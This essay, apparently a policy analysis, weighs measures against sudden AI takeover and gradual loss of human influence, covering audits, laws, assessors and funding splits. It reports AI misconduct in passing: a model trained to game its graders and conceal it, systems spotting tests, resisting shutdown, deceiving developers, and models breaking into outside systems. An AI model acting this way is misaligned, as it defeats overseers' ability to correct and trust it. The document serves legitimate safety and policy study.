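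### Preventing a sudden takeover

A developer that could reliably give a system the goals it intended would have much less to fear from the system's abilities. Researchers can test methods for finding bad goals by training one into a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that graded it and to avoid admitting that it did. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. A goal that arose by accident in a more capable system might be much harder to find.

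Testing before release finds only faults that are fairly common. Suppose a system does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 situations. A thousand tests would miss this about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the system would do it about 10,000 times in its first hundred million uses. Developers can compare their test results with the failure rate after release. If 1,000 tests find no failures, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, so a higher rate after release suggests that the tests were unrealistic or that the system recognised that it was being tested. This comparison comes too late if the first failure is a takeover. Developers also need to test systems before using them internally, since the dangerous systems in *AI 2027* do most of their work inside the company.

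Securing a model's weights stops a thief from running it without safeguards, and it protects the lead that gives a careful developer time. Companies can test their security by paying specialists to try to steal the weights. If the specialists fail, a thief would need more skill or money than they had, which a foreign intelligence agency would have. The absence of any known theft is weak evidence that the weights are secure, because a skilled thief can avoid detection.

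Governments could also limit AI development. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests agreements to build only a certain number of chips or power stations a year. It also suggests not pooling rival companies' computers, because pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. Each country would gain by cheating while the others complied, but power stations take years to build and are hard to hide, so the others could respond in time. Better algorithms are much easier to hide. Freezing training compute would still leave 59% of the growth in capability if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, based on the growth figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Inspectors would therefore have to measure what new models can do as well as count chips.

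Preventing coups requires constraining the people who run AI projects. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. Security rules should limit even senior executives' access. To test for secret loyalties, auditors could have one team plant a loyalty in a model and another look for it, as Marks and colleagues did with a hidden objective. Auditors could also use the chief executive's password to try to change a model's instructions without anyone else noticing.

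### The pivotal act and Critch's objection

Aligning one system may not be enough if another developer can build a dangerous one a few months later. Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that the first group with a powerful enough aligned system would have to use it for a *pivotal act*, a very large step that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used for most AI. He wrote that he did not advocate this, but gave it to show roughly how powerful the step would have to be.

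Andrew Critch had objected a few weeks earlier, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a company intends to shut down its competitors by force, they have good reason to distrust it and try to build advanced AI first. Critch agreed that the world might need to stop dangerous projects, but thought many institutions could do this together. For example, developers could demonstrate the danger to governments, which could then restrict the hardware.

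Yudkowsky and others who defend the idea answer that governments would act too slowly, if at all. Two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had still not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. The short leads among today's developers strengthen this reply, because a careless competitor might need only months to catch up.

But the reply addresses only whether Critch's alternative would work, not his point about trust. A company preparing a pivotal act looks the same from outside as one preparing to seize power, because both need a system that can overpower every rival. Nobody could rehearse the act, so the first real evidence of whether it worked would come afterwards. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were calling for an international ban on building superintelligence, which is closer to Critch's route because it relies on governments to enforce it.

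### Keeping human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome it describes. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of work: measuring human influence, limiting AI influence, strengthening human influence, and learning how to align whole societies of people and machines.

For the economy, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes that statisticians report AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. It also proposes tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make, and how much money the systems spend unsupervised. For culture, it suggests measuring how much of what people read and watch comes mainly from other people. The complexity of new laws might indicate whether citizens can still understand them.

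Some of these figures would be easy to game. A director who approves an AI system's recommendation in 45 seconds can report that she made the decision. Others may reflect trends that predate AI, such as the growing complexity of laws. Looking only at cases where people and the AI disagree might be more informative. If a ministry's staff rejected 50 recommendations last year and the ministry sided with the staff in 48 of those cases, they still had influence, even if they accepted thousands of other recommendations. If it sided with them in only five, they had little influence, regardless of what official procedure required.

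To limit AI's influence, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict the assets AI systems can own, and tax AI revenue progressively. They could spend the money on income for people who lose their jobs and on keeping people employed in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it.

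Such a tax would at least show results fairly soon. In the earlier example, AI-run firms started with 10% of output and grew 20 percentage points a year faster than their competitors. With continuous compounding, as before, they would have about 17% of output after three years, or about 13% if a tax halved their advantage. A government that taxed some industries before others could check whether AI-run firms' share grew more slowly in the taxed industries, as expected.

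Strengthening human influence is harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, as well as AI delegates that argue for a person's interests faster than the person could. They also suggest better forecasting tools, such as betting markets on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. An auditor could check a delegate by picking 100 of its decisions at random and asking its owner to decide the same questions without seeing its answers. Close agreement would be reassuring only if the delegate had not already shaped the owner's opinions. Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry that direct democracy could make the state more vulnerable if AI had pushed the culture in a harmful direction.

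Their fourth kind of work, which they call "ecosystem alignment", is the least developed. An economy can drift from what people want even while every AI system in it follows its instructions, so researchers need to study many systems together. They could build a simulated market in which AI agents trade on behalf of human participants, then change what the participants want. If the market's output hardly changed, the participants would have lost control of it, even if every agent could give a good reason for each trade. Vaid's networks of agents show that experiments with hundreds of agents are already practical, though a real economy is far more complicated.

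### Monitoring across sectors

Kasirzadeh proposes a two-part arrangement. A central overseer would impose strict procedures on developers and coordinate emergency responses. The bodies watching each sector would share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She thinks the present division of risks into "social", "catastrophic" and "existential" leaves gaps between the people responsible for each.

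Sharing reports can reveal a problem that no single regulator would notice. Suppose ten regulators each normally receive four reports a month of AI failures in their sector, and one month they each receive six. If failures are independent, a single regulator would see six or more in about one month out of five, so none of them would be alarmed. Together they have 60 reports instead of the usual 40, and a total of 60 or more would happen by chance in only about one month out of 500, so the failures might have a common cause, such as a faulty model used in all ten sectors.

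Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out which thresholds these bodies should watch for or how to add up different kinds of damage. Until someone does, resilience may be easier to improve than prediction. A city could practise running its hospitals and payment systems without AI and measure how long they take to work normally. If that time falls from one exercise to the next, the preparations are helping, whichever trigger eventually comes. The exercises would also protect against gradual disempowerment by keeping people in practice.

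### Where measures conflict

Central control of AI could make a rogue system less likely but a coup easier. Suppose five companies are developing powerful AI, and each has a 4% chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. A government that merged them into one project, with the same 4% risk, would cut that risk by more than three-quarters. But suppose the merger also raised the chance of a coup by the people in charge from 1% to 15%. The overall chance of disaster would then fall only from about 19% to 18%. These numbers are hypothetical, but anyone proposing a single project needs to estimate both risks.

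Forethought warns that a single project could lead to autocracy, and prefers arrangements that keep power divided. For example, one country might lead the world while several companies within it hold the technology, or a coalition of democracies might share control.

This conflict has already come up in American policy. On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier systems. The letter objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Early access helps officials find dangerous capabilities before criminals do, but it also gives a few people the exclusive access that worries researchers who study coups. If the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell which officials have that access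 or what they may do with it.

Another conflict concerns obedience. A system that refuses illegal orders is a useful check on a would-be dictator. But a system that decides for itself which orders are legal might also resist when its developers try to correct it or shut it down. Developers could try to train it to refuse to take part in a coup but never to resist shutdown. Testers would then have to check both behaviours in the same model, because training that improves one may damage the other.

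Some remedies for gradual loss conflict with each other. If, to protect citizens, the state regulates AI's influence on culture, it gains power over what they believe about the state.

Transparency is useful on almost every account. If a government had to publish the instructions it gives its AI systems, journalists could look for signs of loyalty to one leader, and researchers could count the decisions that no longer involve a person. But publishing a full description of how a company guards its weights would help thieves. Forethought also suggests requiring human supervision of work done by robots. This would slow a sudden industrial expansion and keep people involved in production, as long as the supervision did not become a formality.

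Expiry dates could make the conflicts less dangerous. Forethought recommends that major new AI laws and institutions lapse unless legislators renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An emergency AI project could also begin on temporary terms, as could a law allowing companies without human directors. An expiry date works only if legislators can refuse renewal in practice, which becomes less likely as people grow more dependent on the arrangement.

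### What current rules would detect

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. They must also, by default every three months, send the state a summary of any assessments of that risk from their internal use of the models.

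Most of these duties depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If a hundred separate accidents each killed 40 people, none would reach the threshold, despite a total of 4,000 deaths.

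The law also requires incident reports later than someone worried about a takeover would want. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The main trigger that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. The four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems would probably not have required a report, since they injured nobody and the models did not deceive the company.

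According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois share one core template. New York's RAISE Act has the same trigger for deception (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It gives developers less time to report (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and lets a new state office make further rules. All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

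| Rule | Normal deadline for reporting an incident | Outside check | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The developer describes how it uses third parties | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new state office with power to make rules | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | None | Independent auditor and board committee | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |

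The audits are the main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay may not depend on the result. They examine the developer's internal controls and whether it has complied with the law, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

In California and Illinois, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a president who legally replaced officials with AI systems loyal to him. But Illinois requires large privately held developers to disclose everyone who owns 5% or more, which at least helps to show who could control a system.

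These laws don't track a slow loss of human influence and weren't written to. A California state department must review each year which models and developers the state's law should cover, but it isn't required to reconsider the definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois agency can recommend any change to its state's law, starting with a report due by January 2029. Legislators could start with a small addition to the summaries on internal use, such as the share of research decisions that AI systems make without human review.

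The White House accord calls for broader monitoring than the state laws do, but it has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and to prevent unintended hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor check these controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the results. This could catch a dangerous system earlier than the state laws' incident reports would. But the risks the accord covers are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that access systems they shouldn't. It doesn't address jobs, elections or how much people still decide.

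*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can easily confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but to find out whether the audits work, they would need to know what problems the auditors found and whether the companies fixed them.

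### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside assessors now work inside the companies and don't have to wait for an incident. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike bank examiners, who are backed by a regulator's legal powers, the assessors at both companies depend on agreements with the companies they assess.

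Assessors at an AI developer are better placed than any state agency to notice a hidden goal or a secret loyalty in a model, if their scope includes looking for one. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic also comes close to measuring the gradual loss of human influence within one company, because it estimated how much of the acceleration in research came from AI. But assessors at a developer can't see what happens to the staff of the banks and ministries that use its models.

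Outside attention has already helped uncover a case that Anthropic had missed. The company found the fourth of its unauthorised-access cases while gathering material for METR. Assessors could estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered by searching separately from the company's staff and comparing lists. Suppose the staff find 20 serious incidents and the assessors find 10, with five on both lists. The assessors have found a quarter of the incidents on the staff's list. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, there were about 40, of which 15 are on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious incidents.

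## How to divide effort between the two

No government, company or charity can pay for every measure against both kinds of failure, so the choice between them should depend on leverage, meaning how much the next unit of work reduces the total risk. Putting most of the money into preventing whichever failure seems likelier would be a mistake if more work would hardly change that risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sudden takeover has a 20% probability and gradual loss of human influence has a 10% probability. Putting *x* units of effort into a risk multiplies its probability by e^(−*kx*), where *k* measures how effective the work is. If *k* is 1 for both, one unit cuts a risk by 63%. With two units to divide, the best split is about 1.35 on sudden takeover and 0.65 on gradual loss.

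| Units on sudden takeover | Units on gradual loss | Sudden risk left | Gradual risk left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.7% | 10% | 12.7% |
| 1.35 | 0.65 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| 0 | 2 | 20% | 1.4% | 21.4% |

When work on both is equally effective, each bit of effort should go to whichever risk is larger at that point, so the best split leaves them equal. (The total adds the risks as if only one could happen, but treating them as independent hardly changes the split.)

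Suppose instead that work on gradual loss is only a quarter as effective (*k* = 0.25). All the effort should then go to sudden takeover, which leaves a total risk of 12.7%, compared with 13.7% under the earlier split. By the end of the second unit, though, work on sudden takeover reduces risk only slightly faster than work on gradual loss would at first, at a rate of 2.7 percentage points per unit compared with 2.5. If a third unit became available, about three-quarters of it should go to gradual loss.

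The more likely risk can also get much less of the effort. If *k* is 0.1 for sudden takeover and 1 for gradual loss, the best split gives 1.64 of the two units to gradual loss, even though it is half as likely as sudden takeover.

Funders have to choose a split even though nobody knows the real values of *k* and experts may not agree on them soon. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project that brought experts with opposing views on AI risk together for months and produced little convergence.

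### Shared work, conflicts and earlier effort

The example assumes that each unit of work affects only one risk, but some measures help with both, such as exercises in which hospitals run without AI. Such a measure can be the best choice overall even if specialised work is more effective against each risk. If it were 60% as effective against each risk as specialised work, two units of it would cut the total to 9.0%, compared with 10.4% for the best split of specialised work.

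Other measures reduce one risk but increase the other. Suppose each unit spent on preventing sudden takeover also multiplied the risk of gradual loss by 1.2, perhaps because it moved decisions to an agency that few people could influence. The best split would then shift to about 1.16 and 0.84.

The best split also depends on effort already spent. If other people had put two units into sudden takeover before anyone worked on gradual loss, 1.65 of the next two units should go to gradual loss. This holds only if the 20% figure is the risk before their work. Forecasters often estimate the risk that remains after the precautions they expect, and adjusting such an estimate for the same work would count that work twice.

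### Significance, persistence and contingency

The example also treats the two failures as equally bad and assumes that preventing one settles the matter. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to relax both assumptions. They pick a feature of the world, such as people having control over their governments, and estimate how much value an event adds through that feature:

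change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Persistence is how long the feature lasts, given the event. Contingency is the share of that time that depends on the event. Significance is the average value per year during the extra time. In the original illustration, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have been present in the second and third anyway, so the event adds only the first and fourth. Persistence is 4, contingency is ½ and significance is 4.5. Their product is 9, the combined value of the two added periods. When the future is uncertain, the calculation uses expected values and durations.

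We can compare a decisive intervention with a gradual one using two invented cases. In the first, auditors find a hidden goal in a system before its developer deploys it, which cuts the chance of a takeover that year from 2% to 1%. Without a takeover that year, people keep control for another 1,000 years on average, and each year of control is worth 1 unit. The audit therefore raises the expected duration of human control from 980 years to 990. In the second case, a law requires public services to practise working without AI. This preserves their ability to do so for 50 years instead of 20, and each year of that ability is worth 0.2 units because it shortens outages.

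| Intervention | Significance | Persistence | Contingency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of one system | 1 | 990 years | 1% | 10 |
| Law on practising without AI | 0.2 | 50 years | 60% | 6 |

The audit wins despite its low contingency, but only because of the assumed 1,000 years. If further takeover attempts followed and people could expect to keep control for only 100 years, the audit would score 1. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that, under a range of assumptions, believing in high existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. People who survive this century gain less if the next is just as dangerous. The case is stronger if humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is unusually high but will later fall.

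The law's score may be too low, since keeping the ability to work without AI might also prevent a permanent loss of human influence. If the law raised the chance of keeping control for 1,000 years by half a percentage point, that would add 5 to its score and put it ahead. MacAskill and colleagues allow several features to be added up in this way when their values are separate. But any particular estimate of that increase would be hard to defend, and the ranking depends on it.

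### Ord on doing the work at the right time

The same work can be worth far more in one decade than in another. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives reasons both to wait and to hurry. The main reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a distant risk may find that it was the wrong risk, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make the work easy.

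Some work is better done early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens, and people who learn skills sooner have longer to use them. An hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also benefits from an early start because its stages have to be done in order. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much then as later.

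When Ord was writing, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, so he recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, with more research on specific risks after that. That decade ended in 2024, so his argument now favours much more direct work than it did then. Some work on gradual loss is also urgent because it can't be done later. For example, a statistics office can't go back in 2036 to record how often officials overruled AI systems in 2026.

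Ord later added a reason for early research that he had learned from Owen Cotton-Barratt. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work earlier and on risks that might come early, because they don't know when they will have to face each one. Suppose the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the total done before the risk arrives, and that total is 1,000 years if the risk arrives early and 10,000 if it arrives late. An extra year is then worth ten times as much in the early case. Even if the early case has only a 20% chance, preparing for it is worth two and a half times as much as preparing for the late one (0.2 × 10 against 0.8 × 1).

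This seems to favour work on sudden takeover, but the date that matters is the point of no return, which could come early for gradual loss too.

### Are we living at the hinge of history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". If he was right, people who care about the distant future should probably spend their money now. Otherwise they might do better to invest it, since money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

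In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person at that time can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Influence in this sense depends partly on what people know. A hunter-gatherer whose choice happened to shape all later history would have lived at a pivotal time, like someone making the first draw from the Pólya urn. But the time would not have been influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have known what to choose.

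MacAskill gave two arguments against the claim that people alive today are among the most influential ever. One starts from base rates. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that any given person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, it is one in a hundred million. Even in the second case, raising the chance to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 10 million. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of about 3. The evidence about this century consists mostly of informal arguments, and people easily overrate the importance of their own time.

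The other argument is that influence has been growing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, knew almost nothing about existential risks, and accepted slavery. We would rather that person had left us the money than spent it on improving the distant future. People in later centuries will probably know much more than we do, so by the same reasoning we should leave our money to them.

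MacAskill took seriously some arguments that people alive now are unusually influential. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a small group can affect everyone. Economic growth is also too fast to last. If it continued at 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's entire economy for every atom in the galaxy. He concluded that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but that there is no strong reason to think they are alive now.

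Other researchers objected to how he set up the question. Greg Lewis pointed out that donors need to compare the present only with times to which they can pass on their money. MacAskill accepted this but thought today was still unlikely to be the best time in the next thousand years. Ord proposed a different starting probability that gives more weight to early generations. MacAskill rejected it, partly because it could produce inconsistent results.

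*The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) makes a more damaging objection to the base-rate argument. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy, but Parfit thought this period was critical partly because humanity might not survive it. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, then someone alive now has at least a one in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on (0.1 × 1/7,700). Raising that chance to one in ten takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 8,600, which is still a lot but far less than 10 million. The objection works only for someone who already takes near-term extinction seriously.

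Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts persuading people to become impartial altruists as investing, but seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as spending. The claim that influence has been growing depends on where that line is drawn.

The hinge debate is more about when to spend than about which failure to prevent, but both failures limit how long it makes sense to save. If a fund grows by 5% a year and the point of no return has a 5% chance of arriving each year, waiting gains nothing (1.05 × 0.95 ≈ 1). MacAskill later estimated that the variance in how well the future goes will fall by a third this century, which also makes a long wait look less attractive than it did in his earlier paper.

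### Do short timelines deserve priority?

Many people who expect advanced AI soon argue that they should concentrate on the scenarios where it comes soonest, because takeover is more likely in them and fewer people will have prepared. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor reply by comparing how much good a person's work would do in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They leave aside how likely each world is.

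Work on the transition to advanced AI can have two kinds of impact. The value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without one. The value of improving that future, for example by preventing coups, is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance that no AI takeover happens. Work on gradual loss is mostly of the second kind, so it helps only if people also avoid an AI takeover.

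MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. Taylor rated a 2035 transition 29% higher than a 2027 one, and MacAskill rated it 54% higher. Both also rated 2035 well above 2045. They worried that a very fast transition would concentrate power in a few hands, and that China would be more likely to lead in a late one. On these estimates, a researcher who thinks 2027 and 2035 are equally likely should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many percentage points as in 2035. If they think 2027 is half as likely as 2035, the reduction would need to be about 2.6 to 3.1 times as large.

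Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately might meet the first of these conditions, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI comes soon. Funders should give more weight to AI arriving in 2035, since new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, a rate that would make it two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour focusing on timelines of more than ten years for work on improving a future without takeover.

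MacAskill and Taylor say that short timelines might have come out ahead if they had made their estimates on a different day. The estimates also depend heavily on guesses about how China would use a decisive lead. The general point that preventing one failure is worth less if another is likely to follow is more reliable. Some work on gradual loss may still need to start early, since people may come to depend on AI long before 2045.

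### Waiting too long and spreading too thin

Someone who expects one decisive moment may wait to act until they see it. Early in the COVID-19 epidemic, infections in Britain doubled about every three days, and people who died usually did so about three weeks after catching the virus. Infections could double seven times in those three weeks, so a government that waited for deaths before acting faced an epidemic about 128 times larger than when those people were infected. A funder who waits for an AI system to attempt a takeover could also act too late, and if the failure is gradual, there may be no such event.

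Someone who expects only slow damage may set aside too little for an emergency. The World Health Organization roughly halved its budget for outbreaks and crises for 2014–15, while giving more attention to chronic conditions such as heart disease. Laboratories confirmed Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, but the organisation did not declare an international emergency until August, and more than 11,000 people died. Chronic diseases kill far more people than Ebola does, so the shift in attention was defensible, but the cuts, which included emergency staff, were one of several reasons for the slow response.

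A funder can reduce both errors by keeping a reserve and deciding in advance when to spend it. It might fund work on takeover if a leading model's weights were stolen, or work on gradual loss if a ministry started siding with its AI system in most disputes with its own staff. Some funders can already act quickly. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets about 40 people approve grants outside its main rounds, from a combined budget of about $20 million.

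### Where money and people go now

Manifund lists what the main funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and what it expects them to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
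| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |

Including the smaller funders, the totals are about $570 million and $1.85 billion. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient says its billion is for catastrophic risks, which may include some outside AI.

Neither these figures nor more detailed breakdowns separate work on sudden takeover from work on gradual loss. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of that fund's grants under AI and 7% under biosecurity. In 2026 the largest part of SFF's main round was its "Freedom" track, at $31 million, but projects in that track could be about coups, surveillance or the slow loss of influence.

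Counts of people are a little more informative. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its technical list has about 120 people at groups classed under interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) and 100 at groups that mainly evaluate models. The list has no category for gradual disempowerment, and the only group under "lock-in risk" has two people.

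More than two people work on gradual loss, because the count lists some researchers who study it under other labels. Interpretability could help to find a secret loyalty as well as a hidden goal. The count also leaves out most of the economists, lawyers and trade unionists who study or resist the replacement of workers, few of whom would call their work AI safety. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low.

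Specialists in AI safety probably spend much more effort on sudden failures than on gradual loss, but the size of the gap is unknown. Even a large gap would not show that the next grant should go to gradual loss. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a lack of existing work on a problem is a reason to do more only when returns diminish, so that the first people to work on it achieve more than later ones. Funders could at least measure the gap by recording which failures each grant is meant to prevent, and allowing a grant to count towards both.
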